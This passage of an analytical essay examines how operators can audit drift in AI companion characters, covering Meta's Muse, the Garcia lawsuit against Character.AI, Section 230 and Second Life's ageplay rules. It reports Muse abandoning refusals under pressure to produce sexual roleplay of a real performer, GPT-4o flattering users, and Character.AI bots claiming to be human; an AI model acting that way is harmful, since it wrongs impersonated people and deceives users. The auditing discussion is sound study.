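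If users consent, a better method is to copy a long-running account, clear the copy's memory and ask both the same questions. If only the original flirts, the stored history is the cause. The volunteers may not be typical, and the people with the most intimate histories seem least likely to share them.

Testing can also miss rare failures. If 1,140 conversations contain no case of a very serious behaviour, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 380, which would mean a great many conversations on a large service. Meta says that no evaluation is exhaustive, so it also uses automated systems to look for unexpected problems in live traffic on Muse Spark, the model behind its agent.

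A company can monitor a character live only if it can read the conversations. At launch, Meta promised a confidential version of Muse later in 2026, in which only the user would hold the key to their data and conversations. This would improve users' privacy, but Meta would have to rely on tests, complaints and volunteers for evidence of how the character behaves in that version.

A text-only audit can also miss a change in presentation. Meta began adding voice and expressive avatars to the Muse app on 5 November, according to its *Give Your Muse a Voice* (2026). The same sentence may come across quite differently with a voice and a moving face, so such a change calls for new tests even if the model is the same.

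### Four possible causes

Once the auditor has found a change, the operator still needs to find its cause, and each possible cause calls for a different comparison. Users may have changed the character, through anything from a single chat to feedback training. The company's marketing may have led people to expect something different. Someone may have changed the rules on purpose, or a new model may behave differently from the old one.

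| Possible cause | What to compare | Result that points to it |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Long-used accounts and new ones, on the same model and system prompt | Only the long-used accounts have changed |
| Marketing | Live conversations and the fixed test set | More people ask for the behaviour, but the test results stay flat |
| Deliberate policy | Old and new instructions, on the same model | The new instructions produce the change |
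| Model update | Old and new models, with the same instructions | The new model produces the change |

Operators can easily mistake the effects of marketing for drift. If 5 per cent of conversations include a request for sexual talk and the character agrees to 40 per cent of those requests, 2 per cent of all conversations turn sexual. If an advertising campaign then doubles the share of conversations that include a request, 4 per cent turn sexual, although the character treats each request as before. An operator watching only live traffic would see the rate double and might look for a fault in the model.

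The operator can tell whether new instructions or a model update caused the drift by testing all four combinations of old and new model with old and new instructions. If the new instructions raise the rate of the drifted behavior on both models, the instructions caused it. If the rate rises only when the new model runs with the new instructions, the drift required both changes, and the operator can reverse whichever is easier.

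User influence is harder to isolate, because users' ratings reach the character through a model update. To separate their effect from the rest of the update, the company would have to retrain the new model without the ratings, which OpenAI didn't report doing after its sycophantic update to GPT-4o. Policy can also enter through training. The system prompt may then look unchanged, and the evidence will be in the instructions the company gave to the people who built and graded the model.

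The operator should first check whether the character has changed. A behaviour that reporters discover in October may have been there since launch.

### Muse before the memes

Outsiders lack much of this for Meta's Muse. Meta launched it for adults only on 8 September 2026. In the announcement, Meta described an agent that books travel, fills in forms, negotiates for its user and turns long-term goals into plans, and referred readers to *How We Designed Muse* and *How We Built Safety Into Muse* for more detail. The announcement itself didn't mention Jolly, the mascot, and had no rule allowing or forbidding sexual conversation, so readers can't tell from it whether a sexual reply from Muse departed from the character Meta intended.

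Meta had good reason to consider this beforehand. Fortune (2026) reported that the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, had opened an inquiry in September 2025 into how Meta and six other companies protected children who used chatbots as companions. In January 2026, Meta stopped teenagers from using any of its AI characters.

Meta had also written detailed rules for earlier products. In August 2025, the programmer Willison (2025) drew attention to a Reuters report on a leaked Meta document of more than 200 pages, which defined acceptable chatbot behaviour for staff and contractors. Reuters found that the rules had allowed the chatbots to hold "sensual" chats with children. Willison thought the contents grim, but regretted that companies keep such documents secret, since they are some of the best descriptions of how a system should behave. Because Meta wrote such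 detailed rules, it probably also made a deliberate decision about sexual talk in its main new product, though this is an inference from its past practice.

Meta had also updated the model six days before the launch, releasing Muse Spark 1.3. Wang told Axios that the update would help with personal agents (*Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues*, 2026). Finding out whether it also affected how Muse handles sexual requests would require running the same tests on the previous version.

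### What the memes changed

The mascot, Jolly, arrived after the launch. *People Are Already Lusting After Meta's New AI Assistant Muse* (Landymore, 2026) compared it to a cross between a Labubu (a collectable toy monster) and one of the bean-shaped figures in the game Fall Guys. On 23 September, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, posted a suggestive picture of Jolly on X, with a caption teasing people for being "way too thirsty for muse". He posted more the next day, and other users made their own.

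Wang's caption implies that users posted first, but Landymore thought he was plainly inviting people to make more, and it remains unclear who started. In one exchange reported by The A.V. Club, Wang posted a picture and a user responded with a cruder one. The A.V. Club also found other Meta employees posting sexualised memes, and took this for an attempt at viral promotion. GitHub and Spotify used much tamer versions to advertise their connections to Muse.

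Dellinger (2026) judged in *Don't Believe His Lies* that spreading the mascot looked like Wang's personal project. There is no public evidence that Meta planned a sexual campaign, but when a senior executive spends days posting such pictures of his company's mascot, the public can reasonably treat them as the company's marketing. Users and Meta both contributed, but no one has counted the posts to find out how much each did.

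The memes changed what people associate with Jolly. Justin Joseph, the public relations academic, told Sataua that launching a character is like launching a celebrity into popular culture, and a celebrity's reputation is never wholly under the manager's control. A picture on X doesn't alter the model that answers a Muse user, though it could do so indirectly by prompting more people to try sexual requests or by turning up in a web search. Nobody outside Meta has the data to measure either effect.

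People also argued about how old Jolly looked. On 26 September, WIRED magazine ran a story headlined *Meta's Muse Is Adults-Only. Why Does It Look Like a Kids' Toy?* (reproduced by ClawBeat, 2026). Meta didn't answer Sataua's questions about Jolly's design. OpenAI said it chose cartoon figures for Dots because its designers wanted something approachable that wouldn't get in the way of work, and that distinct figures also help people tell several agents apart.

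The complaint grew as Muse spread to Canada, Japan and Singapore. In November, TechRadar's *Is Mark Zuckerberg's cute new AI assistant a surveillance trap?* reported warnings from child-safety campaigners about Muse and Muse Charm, a planned keychain device that resembles a Tamagotchi electronic pet. Users can't have caused this problem, since Meta chose a toy-like mascot for a product it restricts to adults, but the sexual memes made the mismatch much more uncomfortable.

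### What Meta allowed the agent to do

The first widely reported test of the agent itself came on 12 October, nearly three weeks after Wang's first meme. WIRED reporter Reece Rogers asked Muse for sexually explicit text and got it. According to *A Muse-zal lehet lucskos témákról is beszélgetni* in the Hungarian magazine PCWPlus, Meta replied that Muse permits adult conversations because it is for people aged 18 and over, and that these conversations take place on a private, secure machine only the user can access. The company added that Muse doesn't block legal adult behaviour.

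Meta had responded differently a year earlier. In 2025 the Wall Street Journal held hundreds of test conversations with Meta AI, the company's older chatbot, and got sexual ones, including some on accounts registered to minors. Meta dismissed those tests as "contrived", according to heise online's *Meta AI*. The accusations differed because the 2025 ones involved children, so the two replies don't prove that Meta changed its mind. But in its 2026 reply, Meta treated the behaviour as a permitted use and didn't suggest that Muse had malfunctioned or that users had tricked it.

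The dates make it less likely that Meta discovered what it was publicly defending only when a reporter called. 林 (2026), in *Muse成人對話引爭議，Meta區分私密聊天與社群推廣*, a Taiwanese news report of 19 October, found that Meta had last updated Muse's supplementary terms on 8 September, the day of the launch. They already required users to be 18 or older and banned intimate images of people who hadn't consented, child sexual abuse material and violations of other people's privacy. 林 lists no ban on sexual text for consenting adults. That doesn't mean the terms permitted it, but it fits the position Meta took in October, and there is no sign that Meta loosened its public terms after the memes.

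Other companies made different choices. PCWPlus reported that OpenAI doesn't let Dots take part in such conversations, and that xAI's Grok tries to steer them elsewhere. Dots also has cute figures and comes from a large company, so a cute character doesn't inevitably lead to sexual replies. The comparison is rough, because Dots was only two weeks old when WIRED ran its test and may have attracted different users.

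The critics whom PCWPlus quoted objected to the policy itself. Ben Winters of the Consumer Federation of America considered it careless and part of a habit of putting dependence and heavier use ahead of safety. Calli Schroeder of the Electronic Privacy Information Center didn't dispute the security of Meta's machines, but was more worried that someone could break into a user's account and use the chats for blackmail. Her point is stronger for Muse than for a chatbot that only chats, because Muse may also have access to the user's email and calendar.

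Another complaint came from adult performers on OnlyFans, a subscription site known for adult material. On 18 October, WIRED reported that they resented Meta's restrictions on their social media accounts while Muse was allowed to talk sexually. *Meta autorise son IA à envoyer des sextos* (Loupia, 2026) described repeated restrictions on their Instagram accounts. Meta's spokesperson Tracy Clayton answered that a private conversation between an adult and an AI is different from promoting a service in public.

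That distinction is consistent with Meta's rules as 林 describes them. On its social networks, Meta restricts sexual solicitation and detailed sexual language, and its limits on nudity cover AI-made images as well as photographs. Wang's pictures were on X, where Meta's rules don't apply. Virtual worlds made a similar distinction between places. Linden Lab, for example, gave each region of Second Life a maturity rating. But the performers also complained about money. Muse has paid subscriptions, so Meta can profit from an agent that talks sexually while it limits how human performers advertise. Clayton's answer explains why the rules differ, but it doesn't make the arrangement any fairer to the performers.

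### Roleplay as a real person

The test that Cole reported in 404 Media on 12 November involved a real person and a scenario without consent. Fans had told Vanniall, an adult performer, that they used chatbots to practise talking to her. With some help, she posed as such a fan and asked Muse to play Vanniall at a convention. A fan had ignored her refusals at a real convention, and she wanted to see whether Muse would stop a user who did the same.

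Muse set limits at first. It agreed to a friendly meeting but wouldn't make her a character who never refused anything, and it replied that her professional work wasn't consent to intimate roleplay. But later in the exchange it produced a sexual roleplay with a character Cole describes as indistinguishable from her, and went along with the supposed fan's advances.

Meta is less likely to have intended this behaviour than anything in the October test. The early refusals suggest that Meta had trained or instructed Muse to protect real people, but Muse stopped refusing under modest pressure. It is less certain which written rule the result broke. The ban on non-consensual intimate material that 林 describes concerns images, but the ban on violating other people's privacy might cover a text roleplay.

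It is also a single conversation by someone who was looking for a failure, so it shows that the failure can happen but not how often. An auditor would turn it into a test by trying the same opening with many different public figures and private individuals, on new accounts, and repeating this after every update. Muse changed its answer within one exchange, so neither a community of users nor months of memory is needed to explain the result.

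When Vanniall asked Muse to describe her, it cited the WIRED article of 18 October, including her criticism of Muse. Published writing about the character had therefore shown up in one of its replies within four weeks. The article doesn't appear to have made Muse more permissive, since the refusals came afterwards.

### How much users had to do with it

Users undoubtedly influenced individual conversations. Rogers asked for sexual text and Vanniall kept pressing, and without those requests Muse would presumably have kept to ordinary subjects like calendars. These conversations don't show that users as a group changed the character for everybody. Nor does the fact that the memes came before the first reported test, because no published test from before the memes shows Muse refusing the same requests.

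Company policy is a simpler explanation for the October result. Meta restricted the product to adults from the first day, wrote terms that apparently left room for sexual text, and defended the behaviour when a reporter found it. Feedback training could in principle have contributed too. Axios reported that Meta may use people's queries unless they opt out, so users could influence later models, but nobody has shown that this happened in the five weeks before WIRED's test.

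Users may still have helped shape the policy. Meta had watched people talk to its chatbots for years before Muse, and it may have allowed sexual conversation because it knew that many adults would want it. If so, user demand and company policy are not fully separate causes. Telling them apart is still useful to an operator, because a company can reverse its own policy in an afternoon, while habits learned in training may take months to remove.

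Meta could settle most of this if it has kept a copy of the launch version. It would need to send the same sexual requests to the 8 September and 12 October versions of Muse, using empty accounts with web search off. If the September version complied as often as the October one, neither the memes nor the users had moved Muse.

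## What changes when the other party is a model

An operator who has found out why a character changed still has to decide what the character may do. Virtual worlds offer three decades of rules, and the argument for borrowing any one of them has three premises:

1. Virtual worlds faced the same conduct.
2. The rule worked there, for a known reason.
3. The same reason holds for AI characters.

The first premise is fairly safe, because sexual roleplay, ageplay and scenes that one participant never agreed to occurred in virtual worlds. The second is often weaker than it looks. Operators rarely had a copy of their world without the rule to compare against, so trouble that faded after a rule was introduced may have faded for another reason. The third needs to be checked separately for each rule.

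Roleplayers commonly stop a scene when someone steps out of character to object. This works because the person objecting knows whether the scene has gone too far. A model can also produce an objection, but there is no good evidence that it has been harmed when it does, so this reason for the rule doesn't extend to the model. It still applies to the user, and a character should drop the scene when the user objects. Linden Lab's requirement that adults turn on access to Adult regions carries over more easily to AI characters, because an app setting can also let people choose in advance what they will come across.

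Five differences explain most of the cases where the third premise fails. No second person is present, the conversation is private, the operator can change every copy of a character at once, millions of people talk to the same character, and the company's own system writes the character's words.

### No second person in the scene

Many virtual-world rules protect one player from another, so roleplay is easier to govern when the other party is a model. If a user acts out a brutal pirate raid with a chatbot, no other player is frightened, and the operator doesn't need to know whether another player agreed to be raided.

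But when the other party is a model, there is no other player to complain. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide that February. He had spent months talking to characters based on figures from *Game of Thrones*, and some of the conversations were sexual. According to her allegations, as summarised by the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2025), his parents noticed him withdrawing and took him to a therapist, who didn't know about the app and blamed social media. Garcia also alleged that the app had no way to report a problem.

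Harm to the user is harder to govern when the other party is a chatbot, because the user is the only person there and may not want to report a character he is attached to. In a virtual world, another player might have told someone about a child in trouble, though another player might also have caused the trouble.

People outside the conversation can still be wronged by it. If an operator dropped its consent rules because only one person was taking part, someone like Vanniall, the performer Muse imitated, would be unprotected.

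### A private conversation

Some rules in virtual worlds protect passers-by. Linden Lab's maturity ratings, for instance, keep sexual scenes away from people who came to Second Life to look at a garden. A one-to-one chat has no passers-by, so an operator doesn't need most rules about public decency. Meta relied on a similar distinction when it defended Muse's sexual conversations as private.

Passers-by also did some of the policing. A Second Life resident who makes sexual remarks to a childlike avatar in a public square risks a report from a stranger. If a user says the same things to a childlike AI character, nobody sees them unless the company looks. The company can scan conversations, but that means reading some of the most intimate things its users write, which reports from passers-by didn't require.

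Virtual worlds had private messages too, so this is a difference of degree. An AI company can probably learn more from how virtual world operators handled complaints about private messages than from how they kept order in public places.

### One change for every copy

An AI company can change a character directly, whereas a new rule in a virtual world takes effect only as thousands of people learn it and decide to obey. In autumn 2025, after a legal demand from Disney, Character.AI said it had removed Disney's characters from its service, according to a news report cited in the Kentucky Attorney General's (2026) complaint against the company. *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company announced in October that it would bar under-18s from open-ended chats.

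A company can change a model for all its users at once, and this is the one difference that mostly makes governing easier. It also spreads mistakes, as OpenAI found when an update made GPT-4o flatter users, whereas a careless landowner in Second Life spoils only one plot. The change also doesn't reach a companion that a user has already moved to another company's model.

Control can bring legal responsibility. Judge Anne Conway held that Garcia had sufficiently alleged a duty of care, because the defendants had created a foreseeable risk by releasing the app and were in a position to control that risk. An operator that can correct a character overnight will struggle to argue that it lacked that control.

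### One character and millions of people

In October 2025 OpenAI revealed that about 1.2 million of ChatGPT's 800 million users, or 0.15 per cent, discussed suicide with it each week, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*. In a virtual world of 10,000 people, the same share would be 15 people, few enough for the moderators to know by name. Giving each of the ChatGPT users ten minutes of a moderator's time would take 200,000 hours a week, or 5,000 full-time staff, for this subject alone.

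Replies from a model also have more in common than replies from different people. A thousand players would respond differently to an unhappy teenager, some kindly and some awfully, but copies of one character share a model and a system prompt, so a weakness in either can recur in all of them. A fault that appears in one in 10,000 conversations would occur 1,000 times a day on a service with ten million daily conversations.

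Scale therefore makes it harder to look after individuals, but a character's uniformity across conversations makes testing more worthwhile. An auditor who finds a fault in a popular character learns something about millions of conversations, whereas a moderator who interviews a badly behaved resident learns only about that resident.

### The company's system writes the words

Linden Lab could punish a resident who lied about being a doctor, but it couldn't make him more honest. Garcia said many characters on Character.AI claimed to be human, which a company can train or instruct its characters not to do. Shaping the characters makes them easier to govern than residents, but it may make the company's position harder in American law, because the legal protection that operators of virtual worlds have had may not cover a model's output.

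That protection is Section 230, a law from 1996. It prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that somebody else provided. If one Second Life resident defames another in public text, the resident is liable and Linden Lab generally isn't. Christopher Cox, who co-wrote the law, said in the CGO's *Section 230 Retrospective* (2022) that its basic principle is to hold people liable for the illegal content they create. The service loses its protection if it helps create or develop that content.

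US Congress' *Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act* (1996) poses a difficulty for AI companies because it defines a content provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing information. Several people can therefore be providers of the same text, and a company that wrote part of a reply may be one of them.

*Section 230 After '@Grok Is This True?'* (Villanueva, 2026) explains how courts have decided when Section 230 protects ordinary websites. Roommates.com, a site for finding flatmates, made users answer discriminatory questions. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that the site had helped to develop the resulting profiles and wasn't protected for them. The site was still protected for what users wrote in an open "Additional Comments" box. Another appeals court denied protection to a company whose own processing had allegedly introduced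 errors into public records.

These cases suggest treating a user's description of a character separately from the character's replies. The company has a good claim to protection for the description, because the box where the user writes it resembles the comments box. The company's claim is much weaker for the replies, which are new text from its own model.

The company can argue that its model is a neutral tool, like a search engine, that only rearranges what other people have written. Section 230 partly supports this, since it also defines a category of software that can "pick, choose, analyze, or digest content". The argument is more persuasive when a chatbot summarises a web page than when it invents a declaration of love. Supreme Court Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested during a hearing that Section 230 wouldn't protect chatbots, as GZERO Media reported in *Section 230 won't be a savior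 for generative AI*.

Lower courts have ruled differently depending on what the AI did. *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026), a survey by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes a 2024 ruling that X kept its Section 230 protection when it used AI to moderate posts. In two cases about advertisements, the same California federal court found that Meta might lose protection by using AI to improve or rewrite them. In the more recent case, *Bouck v. Meta* (March 2026), the plaintiffs alleged that Meta's AI had generated the text and images of fraudulent advertisements. The court wrote that Section 230 did not protect that degree of participation, according to Eric Goldman's blog post *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026). A chatbot's replies seem closer to AI-generated advertisements than to AI moderation.

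By October 2025, Character Technologies hadn't claimed Section 230 in its defence, arguing instead that its chatbots' words were free speech. One expert told Fortune (2025) that not claiming Section 230 was a kind of recognition that the defence probably wouldn't work.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to restrict speech, including through lawsuits. Character Technologies asked the court to dismiss Garcia's case, arguing that its users had a right to receive what the characters said. Its lawyer, Jonathan Blavin, compared the case to failed suits over an Ozzy Osbourne song and the game Dungeons and Dragons. "The medium makes no difference," he wrote, in a filing that Courthouse News quoted.

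This argument also transferred a rule from one setting to another, and it failed at the third premise. In May 2025 Conway accepted that the company could assert its users' rights, and she noted that courts had protected video games and social media. But she wrote that the decision depended on *how* Character.AI was similar to those media, not on whether it was, and the company had relied on the similarity without explaining it. Video games are protected because they communicate ideas through characters, dialogue and plot. The company hadn't explained why words that a language model strings together are speech in that sense.

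Conway drew on Justice Amy Coney Barrett's question in an earlier case about whether any human makes an expressive choice when a platform lets an AI decide which posts are hateful. Conway thought Character.AI's output was closer to that situation than to an algorithm carrying out a person's decision. She was "not prepared to hold" that the output was speech "at this stage", but she left open whether chatbot output could be speech.

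Conway's second important ruling concerned product liability, which makes a manufacturer liable for a defective product even if it wasn't careless. The company argued that Character.AI was a service. Courts don't usually treat ideas or words as products, so Conway treated the app as a product where Garcia complained of its design, but not where she complained of the ideas or expressions within it. The design complaints included the lack of age checks and reporting tools, the characters' human mannerisms, and users' inability to exclude indecent content.

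Conway dismissed only the claim that the defendants had intentionally caused emotional distress. At this early stage she had to assume that Garcia's factual allegations were true, so the order contains no finding that the app caused Setzer's death.

The law professor Eric Goldman criticized both rulings on his blog, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*. He thought that strings of words are obviously speech and that the real question was who was speaking, which the company had avoided by relying on its users' right to listen. He also rejected the line between design and expression, because nobody can describe what is wrong with an app without describing what it does. This is a strong objection to treating human mannerisms as a design defect, since a character's hesitations are part of how it talks, but a much weaker objection to treating a missing report button as one.

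The company had a good reason to be vague about who was speaking. The *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) from FIRE, an American free speech group, argued that a model's output carries its developer's expressive choices and should count as speech. If courts accept that, the company gains a First Amendment defence but will find it harder to argue under Section 230 that someone else provided the words.

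No higher court ruled on these questions in Garcia's case. A filing of 7 January 2026 showed that she had reached an agreement with Character.AI, its two founders and Google, which had licensed Character.AI's technology. Duffy reported in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* that the defendants had also settled four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas. The court dismissed Garcia's suit and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case. The parties didn't disclose the terms, and Nolan found no admission of liability in the filings. Character.AI has since filed for bankruptcy, CBS News reported in *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026).

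A settlement creates no precedent, and one district judge's order doesn't bind other courts. *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues* (Calvert, 2026) lists what remains undecided: whether a chatbot is a product or a service, how to prove that it caused a suicide, and whether its output is protected speech. Operators can still learn from the order that missing age checks and reporting tools may expose them to a lawsuit, even if courts later rule that everything their characters say is protected speech.

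### The user as the main author

Some would say that all this overstates the model's role. In a long roleplay, the user chooses the character, sets the scene, decides what happens next and often rejects replies until one fits. On this view, the user is the author and the model is an elaborate writing tool. Ma and colleagues' description of Character.AI users as performers and directors supports this view, and Setzer also wrote as characters he invented. If an adult types out the plot of a murder and the model supplies the dialogue, it would be odd to call the company the main author.

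xAI made a related argument in August 2026, when it sued a user whom it accused of producing child sexual abuse material with Grok. The Next Web's *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* (2026) describes xAI's position as placing responsibility on the user, because Grok had at first refused. In London and Baltimore, meanwhile, xAI was defending itself against claims that the company is responsible for what Grok generates. A user can be guilty of a serious offence without that settling whether the company also did something wrong.

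How much users write varies widely. Most creators in Lee and Joseph's study wrote little beyond a greeting, and Garcia alleged that even custom characters depended mainly on the company's programming and training data. Users may also steer the model without meaning to, as the simulated users in Lu and colleagues' experiments did. A 14-year-old is even harder to treat as the responsible director of a sexual story, particularly on an app that was then rated suitable for 12-year-olds.

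The user may be the main author of the content without being its only author. Section 230's definition of a content provider includes anyone responsible for content "in part", so the company can't regain its protection just by showing that the user contributed more. It would have to show that its own contribution wasn't what made the content unlawful.

An operator can roughly separate the user's influence from the company's by replaying a conversation with the user's sexual requests removed. If the character still turns sexual, the company's model or instructions are supplying the sexual content. If it doesn't, the user was probably directing it, and the operator has to decide whether to allow what that user asked for.

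## Writing a rule for characters whose age is unclear

An operator can find out who turned a conversation sexual by replaying it, but needs a rule to decide whether the character was a child. Linden Lab, which runs Second Life, has been rewriting its rule since 2007.

### From a quiet notice to a broad ban

Linden Lab first restricted the advertising of sexual ageplay. In early 2007, after news that a Dutch prosecutor might bring charges over the activity, it wrote privately to residents whose businesses seemed to cater for it. The lawyer Duranske (2007) reprinted the notice in *Second Life Child Pornography Allegations Draw International Press Attention*. It told residents to take down advertisements and descriptions because the activity might be illegal in some places and the community found it "broadly offensive". The notice didn't forbid the roleplay itself, so a resident could have taken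 it as permission to carry on discreetly.

In May, the German television programme Report Mainz broadcast footage of simulated sex between an adult avatar and a childlike one. It also alleged that people had offered photographs of real abuse in Second Life. The avatars belonged to a 54-year-old man and a 27-year-old woman. Linden Lab banned both accounts and promised to help the police. Duranske pointed out that more than 80 per cent of Second Life's population lived outside the United States by then. Several of those users' countries outlawed such depictions even when no real child took part.

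Linden Lab soon published a statement, "Keeping Second Life Safe, Together", which extended its ban from advertising to the conduct itself. The ban covered sexual acts "appearing to involve" minors, so two adults could no longer defend themselves by proving their real ages. But the sentence that banned these acts also banned depictions of sexual violence, extreme or graphic violence, and "other broadly offensive content".

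Residents protested, mostly about these additions. *Policing Content is a Very Bad Idea* (Duranske, 2007) argued that, read literally, the statement outlawed every military simulation in Second Life and every region devoted to consensual domination. A Linden Lab manager replied that "extreme violence" meant photographs of gruesome deaths and the like, not the violence in ordinary video games. Duranske didn't see why a shooting should be more acceptable than a stabbing. He also corrected fellow critics who invoked the First Amendment, explaining that a private company can ban what it likes.

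Linden Lab was still in an awkward position. In *The boundaries of user created content*, Koster listed complaints an operator might receive, from offensive chat to neo-Nazi propaganda seen by a user in Germany. Some of this material is legal in one country and a crime in another. Many companies therefore offer different versions of a product in different territories, but Second Life put everybody in one space.

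The crackdown also affected people who had nothing to do with ageplay. Linden Lab removed words associated with ageplay from the search database, so a search for "Lolita" returned nothing, although the word is also the title of a famous novel and part of the name of a Japanese-inspired fashion, Elegant Gothic Lolita. A New World Notes article, which Mello shared in *Lolita exiled from Second Life*, described a resident dressed in that style who went into a shop for eyelashes and was told to get out.

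On 13 November 2007, Linden Lab clarified that it was cracking down only on *sexual* ageplay, not on child avatars in general, as Engadget's *Today in Second Life, Tuesday 13 November, 2007* (2007) reported. The narrower policy prohibited "depictions of or engagement in sexualized conduct with avatars that resemble children". This dealt with both complaints, because the policy no longer mentioned violence or general offensiveness, and it plainly allowed an adult to play an eight-year-old at a family dinner. The word "resemble" kept the useful part of the earlier statement, which was to judge an avatar by how it looked rather than by who controlled it.

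Linden Lab hadn't explained how to decide whether an avatar resembled a child, or what counted as sexualised. A year later it removed the sales displays for some child and teenage skins, the textures that cover an avatar's body. The skins had underwear painted on so that the avatar could never be naked, and Linden Lab had approved them. Engadget's *Linden Lab doubles-back on approved skins* (2008) judged them less lewd than a discount store's children's catalogue. Linden Lab seems to have removed the displays because they showed the skins without clothes over them. It rejected the sellers' appeals, citing only its general ban on lewd depictions of minors.

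### The 2024 revision

The next major revision also followed a scandal. In February 2024, a pseudonymous writer on Medium made allegations about the conduct of Linden Lab's staff and others, some of them involving sexual ageplay. The company investigated and announced that its employees and contractors had followed its guidelines. It published a new child avatar policy on 2 May, along with changes to its internal rules, according to modemworld.me's *Linden Lab* (2024).

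Linden Lab explained in an FAQ that the policy treats a resident as using a child avatar if a reasonable person would consider the avatar underage based on its features. Its staff also consider what the resident is using the avatar for. Height, a slim build, gender identity and ethnicity are not enough on their own to classify an avatar as a child. The company declined to publish a list of childlike features, partly because it would teach people how to get around the policy.

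This definition was meant to clarify "resemble", and it partly does. It tells residents whose view of an avatar counts, and it rules out the crudest shortcuts for judging age. At a public meeting a week later, summarised in modemworld.me's *2024 SL Governance meeting week #19* (2024), users of petite, anime and animal avatars asked whether the policy applied to them. Staff answered that it covered anyone "presenting as under the age of 18". Tommy Linden, who had worked on the enforcement team for 12 years, said the team had very rarely acted on appearance alone.

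The rest of the policy relies less on judgement. The Second Life Wiki's *Child Avatar* page, which residents maintain, quotes the prohibitions. Child avatars may not enter Adult regions, attend places where people expect nudity or sexual activity, or be fully nude. From 30 June 2024, their skins or bodies also had to include a "modesty layer", an opaque, built-in covering that differs from the skin tone and can't be removed.

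To enforce earlier versions of the rule, somebody had to witness a sexual act and interpret it. The modesty layer makes one kind of violation technically difficult, and a moderator can check for the layer without knowing what anyone intended. The painted underwear of 2008 was the same idea, which Linden Lab had approved and then penalised before making it a requirement.

Even this fairly mechanical requirement needed exceptions. At the meeting, people objected that putting a bra-like layer on a baby avatar sexualised it. Linden Lab now exempts infants and toddlers whose chests don't present as female. Animal avatars don't need the layer if fur or scales cover the whole body and there is nothing to hide. An adult avatar shrunk to play a child needs one, whatever skin it uses. The company suggested that residents with child avatars could go as a robot when they want to buy furniture from a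 shop that also stocks adult versions.

Second Life's policy lets someone whose profile describes a child visit an Adult region after changing to an adult avatar. This is sensible there because the new avatar replaces the body that everyone sees, but the same rule would be much too lenient for a chatbot, where a user can change a character's age by typing a new one.

### How residents understood the rule

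A rule that depends on a reasonable observer works only if observers roughly agree. Reeves (2018), in *The virtual simulation of child sexual abuse*, studied what Second Life's residents thought by searching 12 months of the official forums for "ageplay" and "age play". The search returned 51 threads with 540 posts. Many of these were advertisements for roleplay that mentioned ageplay only to forbid it. After she excluded these and other unsuitable threads, 20 threads remained, with 263 posts from 91 accounts. She coded the posts line by line, drawing themes from them instead of starting with a fixed list.

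Residents agreed on the principle. Almost all of them condemned sexual ageplay, which they understood as sexual roleplay by adults involving a child avatar. One called it about the only behaviour that everyone in Second Life condemned. The community accepted simulated torture and murder, but even people who described themselves as tolerant of nearly everything condemned sexual ageplay.

They agreed much less about which avatars were children. Many avatars in Second Life were seven feet tall or more, so one with realistic proportions could look like a child beside them. Some residents used five feet three inches as a cut-off, but another pointed out that many real women are shorter. Signs of age also contradicted each other. One resident judging a picture of an avatar saw a childlike body with the face and make-up of a grown woman.

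A rule about manner was no easier to write. Residents argued over "littles", adults who take a childlike, dependent role with a partner but present their avatars as adults. A defender insisted that littles are never child avatars. Another resident replied that the talk, the clothes and the balance of power were the same as with child avatars, and only the shape of the body differed. In its 2024 answers, Linden Lab largely sided with the defender, saying that pet names like "Daddy" don't matter between adult avatars if neither is playing a child.

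This uncertainty made people cautious. Managers of adult regions excluded anyone who looked young, and one said she would ask anyone whose avatar might pass for 15 or 16 to change it or leave. A woman who was four feet eleven in real life, and had built her avatar to match, stated repeatedly in her profile that she was always an adult. Residents who reported ageplay also risked their own reputations, because others wondered what they had been doing in places where it happened.

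The near-unanimous condemnation is weaker evidence than it looks, because defending a banned activity on the operator's own forum would have been foolish. Reeves acknowledges that this may explain the absence of defenders. She also withheld the year to protect the posters' anonymity, so readers can't connect their confusion to a particular wording. Her evidence that observers disagreed about individual avatars is stronger, because people had no obvious reason to pretend to be confused.

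### Why ban it if every participant is an adult?

The case for a ban usually starts with the risk to real children, since people may rehearse in fantasy what they later do, or the fantasy may strengthen a desire that would otherwise have stayed weak. After the 2007 broadcast, DW's *Fantasy or Abuse?* (2007) reported psychologists' concern that such roleplay could encourage real abuse. The evidence for this is thin. Danaher, in *The Gamer's Dilemma*, cites an earlier review by Reeves that found no robust causal link. There is no better evidence for the rival idea that fantasy gives people a harmless outlet, so an operator shouldn't promise that either a ban or a permissive rule will protect children.

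A broader worry is normalisation, in which people who often see sexual depictions of children, with nobody objecting, may come to regard a sexual interest in children as less serious. England and Wales criminalised possession of fantasy images of child abuse in 2009 partly for this reason, according to Reeves. Such an effect would spread through many people over years, so it is hard to measure or rule out.

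Others think the depiction is wrong regardless of its effects. One argument is that it makes inequality erotic. This argument doesn't depend on the missing evidence about effects, but it applies to far more than ageplay. Some residents in Reeves's study made much the same complaint about simulated rape, which Second Life allowed between consenting adults.

Objectors answer that no child is present and that people should be free to imagine terrible things. About half of the online comments DW reviewed opposed police action on these grounds. Art is also at risk, because a rule that doesn't distinguish a serious novel about abuse from a sexual fantasy will suppress both.

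Free expression is a much stronger objection to a criminal law than to a company's rule, because a criminal law can send people to prison, while users refused by a chatbot can still write the story themselves. A company can therefore reasonably act on weaker evidence than a legislature, provided its rule is narrow enough that the chatbot doesn't constantly refuse adults who are playing adults.

AI companies' own models write part of the scene, which gives them another reason for such a rule, one that Linden Lab lacked. A company can decide that its product won't sexualise a child without settling whether fantasy causes abuse.

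### The gamer's dilemma

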